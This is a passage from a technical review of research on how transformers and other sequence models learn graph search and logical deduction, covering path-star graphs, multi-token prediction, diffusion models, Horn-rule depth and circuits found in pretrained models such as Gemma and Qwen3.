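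The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms their accuracy was about 1/d, the same as picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. This is strong evidence that the models had learned the one-edge lookup and nothing about the goal.

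Reversing the target made the task learnable, even for models trained from scratch. The model now writes H, G, D, B, A, and only one edge leads into each node. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) explains that the cheat still works in reverse, but now gives the correct path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct path from the model during training, so that it had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but some learned the easier graphs. In one of the successful runs, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal. The answer still ran from start to goal, so the model learned the answer's steps in reverse order.

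*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the path-star failure to optimisation, because a transformer can learn the backward solution after a simple change to the training objective.

### Giving the model smaller problems

Next-token training fails on the simple path-star graph but worked on the 16-node trees. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, offers an explanation that fits both results. A model can learn the search if training also includes smaller versions of it. The 16-node trees provide these because some forks are only one or two edges from the goal, while others are much further away. In path-star graphs of a fixed size, the only fork is always at the full distance.

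Frydenlund first confirmed that an eight-layer transformer fails under standard training even on path-star graphs with nine nodes, the size of the one drawn above. Several changes made small graphs learnable:

- Hiding or replacing some of the correct path in the input. If B is hidden, the model can't use it to find D, and may instead climb from H through G to D. Finding B takes only one more step.
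- Choosing the goal from anywhere on the arm. If the goal is D, the model has to climb only from D to B.
- Training on graphs with arms of different lengths, or on trees with forks along the path to the goal.
- Training the model to rank the nodes still to come, instead of predicting only the next one.

Some of these changes leave the one-edge lookup available, so the shortcut alone can't explain the failure. But Frydenlund measured accuracy, so the account of which lookups the model makes is an interpretation. All the methods did worse on larger graphs. An earlier study by other researchers found that moving the goal along the arm didn't help. With settings closer to the original ones, Frydenlund got only three successes in 20 runs, which may explain the disagreement.

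In another experiment, the model could first list the nodes of the correct arm in any order and then write the path. A person would probably list them from the goal backward, and the model learned this order easily when training prescribed it. When training accepted any order, some models solved small graphs, but they didn't discover the backward order. This kind of model evidently doesn't adopt a direction just because it is easy to learn.

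### Models that can fill in the path in any order

Discrete diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, so they don't have to write from left to right. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026), such a model solved path-star graphs by filling in the path from the goal to the start.

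The researchers then built graphs with forks at both ends. The model began in the middle of the path, at a node it could determine without resolving either fork, and worked outward in both directions. This is the most direct test of branching, because the model could write the steps in any order and its order changed when the graph did.

Left-to-right models needed far more training examples than diffusion models as path-star graphs grew. But when Trainin and colleagues had both models output the reversed path, or only the first step after the start, they needed similar numbers of examples. The diffusion model's advantage therefore seems to come from being able to leave the hard first step until later.

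Unlike Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, these left-to-right models learned some of the graphs. Trainin and colleagues trained them to predict the tokens of the graph description as well as the path, and found that this was critical. This is another modest change in training that makes the first step learnable.

### Writing forward while searching backward

A left-to-right model can also search backward while writing the path forward. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. At inference, they used only the next-token prediction, so the models still wrote their answers from start to goal.

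On path-star graphs like the one above, next-token training remained at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict just one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. Removing the Clever Hans cheat doesn't fully explain the improvement, because multi-token training also did better in most settings on binary trees with a fork at every step, where the cheat doesn't work. Next-token training did improve with more data on those trees.

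Huang and colleagues studied the mechanism in a two-layer transformer on a smaller graph with paths of three nodes, such as A→B→D. At A, the model has to predict B as the next token and D as the one after it. D is the goal and already appears in the prompt. In the simplified model, the prediction of D comes directly from layer 1, so training on that prediction teaches layer 1 to attend to the goal. Layer 2 can then find the edge that ends in D and read B from it. They prove that training produces this two-stage backward search.

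Similar attention patterns appeared in an eight-layer model on graphs with five arms, but not in the simplified two-layer model after next-token training. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction did not succeed on every path-star graph tested, while training a model to predict its own later internal states did.

The models of Huang and colleagues show why a transformer may write steps in a different order from the one in which it computes them. In a larger example, the six-layer tree model works up the tree from H to B before it writes B. When the two-layer implication model writes A→B and then B→C, however, the written order matches the computation because each token depends on a lookup from the previous one.

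### When the goal's location is hidden

Backward chaining requires information about which edge leads to the goal. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives neither the tree nor the name of the goal. Its only input is its current node and whether that node is a wrong leaf, the goal, or neither. It then moves down to a child or up to the parent, and receives a reward only if it reaches the goal. The model can start its search only at the root.

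The researchers construct a transformer with two attention heads that performs depth-first search. One head finds the children the model has already tried and lowers their scores. The other favours moving up from a wrong leaf and moving down from other nodes. When the model has tried every child of a node, all the downward moves have low scores, so the model moves up.

Yang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can produce this procedure without examples of correct searches. Training on trees one level deep isn't enough, because the model learns to leave a wrong leaf but not an exhausted branch. After further training on trees two levels deep, it can search deeper trees. The proof again uses simplified vectors, and the weights start at zero, with most staying fixed during the second stage of training. This model discovers the tree as it moves through it, unlike the two-layer depth-first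 search that Ma and Sojoudi constructed.

### Which factors have been tested

| Factor | How it affects direction | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Branching on each side | Working from the side without forks takes one lookup per step | Tested directly by Trainin and colleagues in diffusion models, where adding a fork at the goal changed the order |
| Output order | Determines which steps the model can base on tokens it has already written | Tested by Bachmann and Nagarajan and by Maltoni and Ferrara, who reversed the target on the same kinds of graph |
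| Supervision | Determines whether the model gets credit for parts of the search | Tested for accuracy by Frydenlund; Huang and colleagues also examined the direction inside the model |
| Depth | Limits how far the model can search before it writes a token | Not isolated |

The evidence on depth comes mainly from comparing different models. When writing from root to leaf, Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model reached 54% and their six-layer model 99.9%, but the larger model also had feed-forward networks. To isolate depth, one could add layers one at a time to otherwise identical models and record how far from the goal each can still choose correctly at a fork. That distance should grow by one edge per layer if the models chain backward from the goal, and faster if they merge paths.

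## Rules with several premises, and pretrained language models

In the problems described so far, each rule had one premise, so a proof was usually a path. When a rule has two premises, the proof branches, and backward chaining has to split its goal into subgoals. Most of the circuits so far come from small models trained on a single task. Researchers have traced a few in pretrained language models, but only on problems one or two steps long.

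### An AND rule in both directions

Suppose A, B and C are facts and the goal is G. There are five rules:

```
1. A → D
2. B and C → E
3. D and E → G
4. D and F → G
5. A and B → K
```

The reference reasoning tree is now a real tree:

```
G              height 2
├── D          height 1
│   └── A      height 0
└── E          height 1
    ├── B      height 0
    └── C      height 0
```

In the first round of forward chaining, rules 1, 2 and 5 give D, E and K, because all their premises are known facts. In the second round, rule 3 gives G. Rule 4 never applies, because nothing establishes F. K is true but isn't needed for the proof.

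Backward chaining starts from G and finds two rules that conclude it. Either rule would do, but the search has to establish every premise of the one it picks. If it happens to try rule 4 first, it goes like this:

| Step | Subgoals still open |
|---|---|
| Start | G |
| Try rule 4 | D, F |
| Nothing gives F, so go back | G |
| Try rule 3 | D, E |
| Rule 1 gives D if A holds | A, E |
| A is a fact | E |
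| Rule 2 gives E if B and C hold | B, C |
| Both are facts | none |

The six-layer tree model needed to track only one current node. When rules have several premises, a backward search has to track several subgoals and which of them belong to the same rule. A transformer could do this in parallel by marking each subgoal at its own position in the prompt. But after reaching the facts A, B and C, it would still have to work forward to G to check that all the premises of some rule for G hold. This last stage looks just like forward chaining, so a model that establishes D and E before G may still have started its search at the goal.

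Path merging gets harder too. Its counterpart here is to combine rules before using any facts. Rules 1 and 3 give "A and E → G", and adding rule 2 gives "A and B and C → G". With single premises, the combined rule always has one premise as well. With several, the lists of premises grow and the combinations multiply. If every statement above height 0 has two rules and every rule has two premises, the number of different sets of facts that could prove a statement at height h is

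N_h = 2 · (N_(h−1))², with N_0 = 1

as long as no two sets coincide. This gives 2, 8 and 128 for the first three heights, compared with 2, 4 and 8 if each rule has one premise. Forward chaining avoids the problem because it stores only whether each statement holds.

Rules with a single conclusion and any number of premises joined by "and" are a type of Horn clause. An ordinary computer can work out what follows from them in linear time. But the problem is P-complete, so a parallel method that solved every case in a few rounds could be used to solve every polynomial-time problem in a few rounds. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, so the doubling trick for paths probably has no general equivalent for these rules.

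### How many layers deduction takes

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to decide whether a query follows from a list of facts and rules. Each rule had one to three premises. The training problems contained up to 30 different statements and had a depth of up to 6, where depth is the round of forward chaining in which the query first appears. (For an unprovable query, it is the round in which forward chaining runs out of new conclusions.)

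The training problems consisted of random rules. The researchers also tested the models on layered problems, in which a core set of rules leads from each level of statements to the next and random distractors are added. The standard model had eight layers with four attention heads each, and every token in the problem could attend to every other.

During training, each model learned to answer in two ways: directly, with a single verdict, and by writing out the steps first. Neither answer could attend to the other. Vompa and Tammet also added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, to discourage shortcuts. On layered problems with up to 30 statements, the accuracies were:

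| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

With enough layers, direct answers become about as accurate as written steps at the depths seen in training. Vompa and Tammet required direct answers to be within one percentage point of written steps at each of these depths, which took 48 layers on these layered problems and 16 on the random ones. At greater depths, writing the steps was generally still more accurate. Adding heads instead of layers helped less, and the best eight-layer model reached 93.0%.

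Extra layers helped only when the model was also trained to write the steps. Without that training, accuracy on direct answers was 65.6% with eight layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. Guessing would give about 50%.

The number of premises mattered most in shallow models. These are the direct accuracies on random problems of depth 5:

| Layers | One premise per rule | Two premises | Three premises |
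|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The shallow models must get many answers from something other than a full derivation, because two layers are too few to derive five conclusions even with merging, yet they still give 84%. So the 92% with four layers does not show that the model merges, even though four layers are too few to derive the conclusions one after another. The results on layered problems also suggest that the models often skip the full derivation. With one to three premises per rule, the four-layer model scored 84% on random problems of depth 5 but only 58% on layered ones.

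### Measurements and analogies

To find the layer at which a model reaches its answer, Vompa and Tammet rotated the hidden states at each layer to line up with those of the last layer, then applied the model's output weights for "provable" and "unprovable". In the eight-layer model, the correct verdict on the query became readable after about ⌈log₂ δ⌉ layers when each rule had one premise, where δ is the depth, and after about δ layers when each rule had three. At depth 6, this is about three layers with one premise and six with three.

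They also read off the verdict at all the other tokens in the problem. As they added layers, these verdicts matched the true provability of the statements more closely. They take this as a sign of forward chaining. The result fits forward chaining better than a purely goal-first search, because the score includes statements like K in the example above, which no proof of G needs. Scoring such statements separately would make the test sharper.

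The delay to layer δ is weaker evidence about direction, because a shortest proof has the same depth whether it is read from the facts or from the query. The readings are also correlational, because the researchers did not alter the intermediate verdicts to see whether the answer changed. The written solutions in the training data followed forward chaining, and a model that learns to write them with the same weights could easily pick up that direction. The experiment therefore can't show which direction the model would have found by itself.

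Vompa and Tammet also built a model that applies a single layer eight times. On random problems of depth 6, its verdict settled before the sixth pass, but on layered problems it did not settle until the sixth pass. The weights were the same in both cases, so how fast a model reaches its verdict depends partly on the type of problem.

To explain these results, they compare the models with two classical procedures, forward chaining and what they call rule synthesis. Forward chaining should need a number of layers proportional to δ. Rule synthesis combines rules as in the example and could need only about log₂ δ layers. They present these as analogies and did not trace a circuit for either. But the comparison does fit one result, that wider vectors significantly helped only the four-layer models. Those models are too shallow for forward chaining at depths 5 and 6 and would have to store combined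 rules instead.

Neither forward chaining nor rule synthesis fits all the results, as the paper acknowledges. Forward chaining should solve a problem of depth 6 in about six layers, but matching the results obtained with written steps took many more. Rule synthesis might account for the extra computation, but it doesn't explain the readable intermediate verdicts, because combining A→B with B→C produces A→C without proving B. The paper suggests that the models do something in between. It gives one sentence to backward chaining, which splits a query into subqueries, and doesn't test it.

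### Query, rule, facts: Mistral and Gemma

The following studies used pretrained models that had not been trained specifically on the researchers' problems. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B short problems with two rules and three facts. In one problem, C is true if A or B is true, and E is true if D is true. The prompt lists A and D as true and B as false, and the question is whether C is true.

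After four or six worked examples in the prompt, the models wrote a short proof that used one rule ("A is true. A or B implies C; C is true"). Mistral-7B got about 70% of the proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83%, both on a version of the task where the rule with two premises always used "or". Gemma-2-27B got 86% right on the full version, which also included "and".

The researchers studied the first token of the proof, here A. To choose it, the model already has to know which rule the question concerns and which fact settles it. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the queried variable, C or E, and swapped attention heads' activations between the two runs to see which swaps moved the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the important heads fell into four groups. One typical head from each shows the order:

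| Layer | What the head does | Where its attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Finds the rule that concludes the queried variable | Over 85% to that rule's conclusion |
| 23 | Carries the query and rule to the position where the proof starts | About 50% to the queried variable |
| 26 | Looks up the relevant fact | About 60% to the sentence stating it |
| 30 | Selects the first token of the proof | About 80% to the correct variable |

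(For the last three heads, the shares leave out attention to the worked examples.)

More specific swaps supported these roles. When Hong and colleagues exchanged the order of the two rules, the heads that find the rule had the strongest effect, and when they changed the truth values, the heads that look up facts had the strongest effect.

They then kept only 13 heads in their normal state and set every other head to its activation from the run with the other query. The 13 heads preserved 94% of the model's usual preference for the right answer. Removing any of the four groups cut that preference to 17% or less of its usual level, and in three cases the model preferred the answer to the other query.

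The model does only one step of backward chaining. It starts from the queried variable, finds a rule that concludes it, and looks for facts that match the rule's premises. The premises are always among the given facts, so the model never has to turn a premise into a new goal. The detailed evidence on Gemma-2-9B also concerns "or" rules, where one true premise is enough, so it doesn't show how a model would keep track of two subgoals at once.

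The researchers describe the models as "lazy" because the circuit does little until the question arrives. However, the main search could hardly have detected earlier computation. The models have a causal mask, so activations before the queried variable are identical in both runs, and swapping them changes nothing. The facts come after the rules in the prompt, so the model could already have drawn conclusions at the positions of the facts, and this search would miss them. The output format also favours the order they found, since the proof has to begin with the name of a fact.

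Hong and colleagues found that the three-layer transformers they trained on the same task behaved differently, doing some of the work before the question appeared. These models were almost always right, and a linear probe could read part of the answer from the second layer. The GPT-2 model trained on school mathematics also did some of its work before the question appeared. Working ahead may be more useful for models trained on one kind of problem than for a general language model.

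Model size also made some difference. In Gemma-2-27B, several attention heads that look up facts affect the output directly, without going through the heads that make the final selection, so its steps are less strictly sequential. It also has heads that respond to "and" and "or".

### Facts, expression, query: Qwen3

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite order. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", which the model has to complete with "True". The problems cover 11 kinds of logical rule, and while some take one step, others require an intermediate value first. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

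Both Qwen3 models were right about 87% of the time when the facts came first and about 74% of the time when the expression came first. Llama and Mistral scored between 60% and 67% in both orders, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

The researchers replaced the activations of one part of the prompt at a time with an average and measured the damage at each layer. In all four models, replacing the activations of the facts did the most harm in early layers, those of the expression in middle layers, and those of the query in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts.

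The experiment measures where the model still needs information, not the order in which it applies rules, so it does not establish that the model is forward chaining. The model answers right after the query, so whatever it has worked out must reach the end of the prompt by the last layers. That would make the query's positions important late in the network under any procedure. Chen and colleagues take the reordering as evidence that the sequence comes from the model and not from the layout. But by their own definition, they moved the expression relative to the facts, and the query presumably stayed last in both versions.

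Activation patching gives a better clue. For each problem, the researchers made a second version with one truth value flipped so that the answer changed. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered one. When the facts came first, restoring the middle-layer activations at the last token of the expression recovered much of the original answer. This token comes before the query, so the model had already gathered information from the facts there. The query adds little in a problem like the one above, because C is the only variable without a given value. Hong and colleagues' problems have two candidate conclusions, so a model that starts after the query can ignore one of them.

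The facts also stayed important late in the network, especially on two-step problems. Across groups of problems, their late effect correlated with difficulty at about 0.45. So even Qwen3 may go back to the facts after processing the expression, much as Gemma looks them up after finding the rule.

These results apply only to problems that a model answered correctly in both versions. Qwen3-8B did so on 75% of problems when the facts came first, and Mistral did so on 35%. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so the Mistral results may include many lucky answers. In Qwen3, disabling the heads that fetch facts or carry information forward reduced accuracy far more than disabling other heads at random. In Mistral, disabling random heads also reduced accuracy a lot, which makes it harder to tell what any particular group of heads does.

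### Two premises in a row

If the question names the starting point and asks for the end, a model has no goal to work back from. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on this kind of problem. Each prompt mixes together five separate chains of two links, such as A→B and B→C. Given A, the model has to output C.

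Early in training, the model guessed among the five endpoints. It could tell an endpoint from a middle item because only a middle item is also the source of another link. After about 800 training steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. By then, layer 1 copied the source of each link to its target, and the next two layers chained forward one link at a time, with layer 2 using A to find B and layer 3 using B to find C.

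The construction by Sanford and his co-authors merges links in parallel, so it would need fewer layers on long chains. With only two links, though, both methods take three layers, so merging would not have reduced the number of layers the model needed.

Guo and colleagues also tested Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models solved two-link problems in ordinary language, but when the prompt contained a second, irrelevant chain, they guessed between the two endpoints. A small amount of fine-tuning fixed this. A correct answer to a problem without an irrelevant chain is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the links.

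The syllogism is an even smaller case. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted the answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. The early layers favour B, which would repeat the first premise. A head in layer 11 then detects the repeated B and lowers its score, while other heads carry the terms to the end of the prompt, and C ends up with the higher probability.

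To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the argument, and restored activations from the intact prompt. The same head had a strong effect. They found the circuit necessary and sufficient for the types of syllogism on which the model reached at least 60% accuracy.

The model largely rules out the term that links the premises. The prompt has three terms, and one is already used as the subject, so only the right answer is left. This hardly counts as forward or backward chaining. On a longer chain, ruling out one linking term would still leave several candidates.

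*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that when models answer questions using facts remembered from training, they often retrieve the correct intermediate result but don't use it in their higher layers.

### One or two steps are too few

| Study | Model | Problem | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B | Two rules, three facts | 70%, 83%, 86% | 1 |
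| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Truth values and logical expressions | 87%, or 74% with the expression first | 1 or 2 |
| Guo and colleagues | Three-layer transformer | Ten links in five chains | Nearly 100% | 2 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | Two premises | At least 60% on the types the circuit explains | 1 |

These tasks provide almost no evidence about whether models search forward or backward over long chains. Like the one-rule proofs and two-edge paths discussed earlier, they have at most one intermediate statement, which both searches find after one step. They are also too short to distinguish merging from climbing, since the two cover the same distance in their first steps. Hong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both say that longer chains still need testing.

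Vompa and Tammet gave longer problems to open models with around 30 billion parameters, using the same kinds of random and layered rules up to depth 6. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy fell to about 50% on layered problems from depth 2 onward, and below 70% on random problems beyond depth 2. These models therefore provide few successful long deductions within a single forward pass to analyze. The result may not hold for much larger models, or for models trained on such problems.

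When Qwen3-30B wrote out its steps, it stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem, so it could follow the rules under that condition. But the models were prompted to build a forward-chaining proof, starting from the known facts. Their written steps show that they can follow that instruction, but not which direction they would choose without it.

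## Right answers from heuristics that do not follow the path

A model whose computation doesn't match the reference reasoning tree may be using another correct procedure, or it may not be deriving anything at all. The two cases differ in what the answer depends on. In the ten-node tree with goal H, the first step is B because the edges A→B, B→D, D→G and G→H lead from A to H. Forward chaining, backward chaining and path merging use these edges in different orders, but all three depend on every edge, whereas a shortcut can produce B without them.

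Suppose a model always moves to the child that has the most children. B has two and C has one, so the model picks B, which is right for goal H and wrong for goal J. (The one-step look-ahead in the six-layer tree model has a similar weakness.) The rule is still right more often than guessing, because two of the tree's three leaves lie below B. Branches with more children tend to contain more leaves, so a rule like this can score well in training.

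Replacing G→H and I→J with G→J and I→H leaves every node with the same number of children but puts H below C. All three search procedures then switch to C, while the model that counts children still chooses B.

Deleting D→G would make the comparison less clean because it would leave no path to H. It would also unfairly penalize a model that searches the C branch, doesn't find H, and chooses B by elimination. That inference is valid when the task guarantees a path, even though it never uses D→G. After the swap, such a model would find H below C and answer correctly.

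### Connectivity in powers of three

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked out when training produces a correct procedure and when it produces a shortcut. The model receives the full table of edges for an undirected graph, with one row per node, and must decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them.

Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of appearing, almost always got every pair of nodes right on new random graphs. They almost never did on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate groups of ten fully connected nodes. Adding layers and trying many other training settings didn't help.

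To find out why, the researchers analysed a simplified "disentangled" transformer. Its layers append their outputs as new blocks instead of adding them to the existing vectors, which makes each contribution easier to trace. Let M be the table of edges with 1s along the diagonal, and I the identity matrix. The model starts with h₀ = [I, M], and each layer appends

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

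where n is the number of nodes, W contains the learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. At the end, the model adds the blocks together, and a positive entry means "connected".

Setting W to the identity matrix is enough to solve the task on graphs that are not too spread out. In the first layer, h₀h₀ᵀ equals I + M². Multiplying this by h₀ gives the blocks I + M² and M + M³, up to a factor of 1/n. An entry of M³ is positive exactly when two nodes are at most three steps apart, so one layer covers three steps. The next layer multiplies three factors that each contain powers up to M³, so its output contains powers up to M⁹. In general, L layers cover 3^L steps.

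This is path merging with a longer reach than the doubling described earlier. If each node has stored everything within r steps, a node can attend to any node whose set overlaps its own, which may be 2r steps away, and copy that node's set, which extends r steps further. If we ignore the direction of the arrows in the ten-node tree, H and J are eight steps apart. After layer 1, H's set extends as far as B, and F's set includes both B and J. In layer 2, H can attend to F because both sets contain B, so H receives J.

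Ye and colleagues also prove that if no weights are negative, the limit on graph diameter for a model with L layers is 3^L, where the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes. For any such weights, the model fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained models came close to this limit even though their weights could be negative. Accuracy was above 99% for pairs up to nine steps apart with two layers and 27 with three, but was unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine.

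Two layers could have handled the ten-node chains, which have a diameter of exactly nine, so the ordinary transformers failed because of what they had learned.

### Why unreachable pairs favour degree counting

Renumbering the nodes of a graph doesn't change which ones are connected. If a disentangled layer respects this symmetry and has no negative weights, its weights split into two parts. One part compares nodes through their neighbours and builds the powers of M. The other ignores where the edges lead and computes products such as

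M · 1 · 1ᵀ · M = d · dᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones and d lists each node's degree, which here is its number of neighbours plus one because of the 1s along M's diagonal. The score for a pair is then the product of the two nodes' degrees, so the model predicts a connection when both nodes have many neighbours.

These models judge pairs rather than choose next steps, but the example tree shows the same weakness. Without the arrows, B has three neighbours, C has two, and H and J have one each. B scores higher than C when paired with either H or J, so a model that used this score to choose between B and C would pick B for either goal.

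In a typical random graph, nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component, so the heuristic of predicting a path between them works. In a graph of two separate, fully connected groups, every node has many neighbours, so the heuristic wrongly predicts paths between the groups. In a graph of two separate chains, nearly every node has two neighbours, so the number of neighbours is almost no help in telling which chain a node is on.

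Pairs more than 3^L steps apart make the heuristic attractive during training. The powers of M give such a pair a score of zero, so only the degree part can raise its score and reduce the loss. Disconnected pairs push the other way, because the degree part gives them positive scores too. For the loss in the proof, the gradient for a pair's score is

α(1 − R/φ)

where R is 1 for connected pairs and 0 for disconnected ones, φ is the model's estimated probability of a connection, and α is a positive constant. A disconnected pair gives α. A connected pair with an estimated probability of 1% gives −99α, a pull 99 times as strong in the opposite direction. A few unreachable pairs can therefore outweigh many disconnected ones.

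Ye and colleagues prove that the degree part disappears if disconnected graphs have a strong enough effect on training. In a one-layer experiment on graphs with eight nodes, both parts grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. Then the degree part shrank while the other part kept growing.

### Leaving out graphs that are too large

The analysis suggests fixing this by training only on graphs whose diameter is at most 3^L. In the one-layer model trained this way, the part that builds powers of M came to account for nearly all of the weights. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on 20-node graphs of diameter nine or less learned to handle the separate chains and did better on the separate fully connected groups. The evidence for the ordinary transformer is behavioural, because the proof about the two parts concerns the simplified model.

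The limit on the diameter of training graphs shouldn't be too low either. A one-layer model can cover three steps, but it did not generalise to longer chains when its training graphs had a diameter of at most two. Training on graphs of diameter four also worked badly, and a maximum of three gave the best results overall. Saparov and colleagues had already found that models learn little about long searches from graphs that rarely require them. In the connectivity experiments, examples that needed more steps than the network could cover could also harm training, although including a small share of them did not.

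Computing powers of M is exact up to a distance of 3^L but misses connections beyond that. Like backward chaining in a network with few layers, it is a correct procedure with a limited range. Degree counting is not guaranteed to work at any distance. It depends on the training distribution and fails when degree no longer predicts which nodes are connected.

### Shortest paths from distances between edges

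The method in *Spectral Journey* is harder to classify because it uses the whole graph but doesn't trace a path through it. The researchers trained two-layer models to find shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs with up to ten nodes. They used about a million problems for training and half a million from other graphs for testing, renumbering the nodes and shuffling the edges. They reported 99.42% accuracy.

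The researchers derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation from the model's internals. It first builds a line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if the original edges share an endpoint. It then forms the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix with 1s on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) wherever nodes i and j are linked, and 0 elsewhere. Here dᵢ is the degree of node i in the line graph. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every original edge. The numbers from the eigenvectors with the smallest positive eigenvalues tend to change gradually across the graph, so they can serve as coordinates.

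The algorithm then repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

1. Take the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the goal.
2. Use the coordinates to measure the distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
3. Cross the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the goal.

For the ten-node tree without its arrows, the first eigenvector works out as follows:

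| G–H | D–G | B–D | B–E | A–B | A–C | C–F | F–I | I–J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.14 | −0.37 | −0.53 | −0.42 |

If the goal is H, A–B is closer to G–H than A–C is, so the algorithm picks B. If the goal is J, A–C is closer to I–J, so it picks C. It gets the first step right in both cases, unlike the rule that counts children. But on the way to H, it mistakenly goes back from D to B, because B–D is closer to G–H than D–G is. Adding the second eigenvector corrects this step but makes the first step towards H wrong.

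The researchers needed only one eigenvector for about 80% of graphs and used more for the rest. They report 99.32% accuracy for the algorithm, but they seem to have chosen the number of eigenvectors for each graph by checking what worked. If so, 99.32% is a best case, not the accuracy of one fixed procedure. Even if the model and the algorithm have nearly the same accuracy, they may not make the same mistakes.

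The model's internals provide better evidence. In the version with four attention heads, distances between edges after layer 1 correlated at 0.92 with distances computed from the eigenvectors. In layer 2, one head attended mainly to edges at the current node (0.75 on average, against 0.03 for other edges, with each problem's maximum scaled to 1), and another attended mainly to edges at the goal (0.87 against 0.04). The head for the current node also gave less weight to the edge the model had just crossed. This might prevent the step back from D, but the extracted algorithm has no such rule.

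The researchers also predicted that the model would fail if graphs could have more edges than its vectors have dimensions. On ten-node graphs, which can have up to 45 edges, models with 64 dimensions learned the task but models with 32 did not. Models with 32 dimensions did learn it when graphs had at most 25 edges. These results fit the spectral account, but many other methods would also need larger vectors to store more edges.

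The method is approximate because the closest edge may not lie on a shortest path. The eigenvectors depend on every edge, so changing an irrelevant edge usually changes the distances, just as changing the correct path does. The model failed mostly on problems where other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one.

### One graph stored in the weights

A model can also answer from a graph it has memorised. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) takes all its training and test problems from one graph. The prompt gives only the start and the goal, so the model has to get the edges from its weights.

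The ideal method uses two tables, one listing which nodes are adjacent and the other which nodes can reach which. At every step, it moves to a node that is adjacent to the current node and can reach the goal. A one-layer transformer can store both tables and add their entries. For current node i and goal t, the score of a possible next node k is

score(k) = W_edge[i, k] + W_reach[t, k]

With complete tables, this is exact for the stored graph. But Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that ordinary next-token training fills in only part of the reachability table. If no training path to t includes k after the start, the model does not learn that k can reach t.

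Suppose the stored graph is the ten-node tree, and the training paths are A→B→D, A→C and B→D→G→H. The model has learned that B and C are next to A, and that D and G lead to H. It has no record that B leads to H, because B was only the start of that path. When the model is asked for a path from A to H, no node scores high in both tables, so it may go to C or jump straight to D. Any of the three search procedures would join A→B→D and B→D→G→H at B.

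In the trained models, the weights for pairs with a true but unobserved reachability relation were about as low as those for pairs with no path. Increasing the model size to six layers with six heads helped only slightly.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, measured the effect on 100-node graphs. They sorted problems by degree, which here means the number of steps from the start to the first node that the training data shows leading to the goal. The problem from A to H has degree 2, because D is the first such node. The last column gives results for a model that also learned to predict the token after next, using extra layers and information about the true next token during training:

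| Degree | Next-token training | With two-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 43.8% |

Every edge of the graph was in the training data, so the low scores aren't due to missing edges. The baseline still reached 89.3% overall, because most test problems had a low degree.

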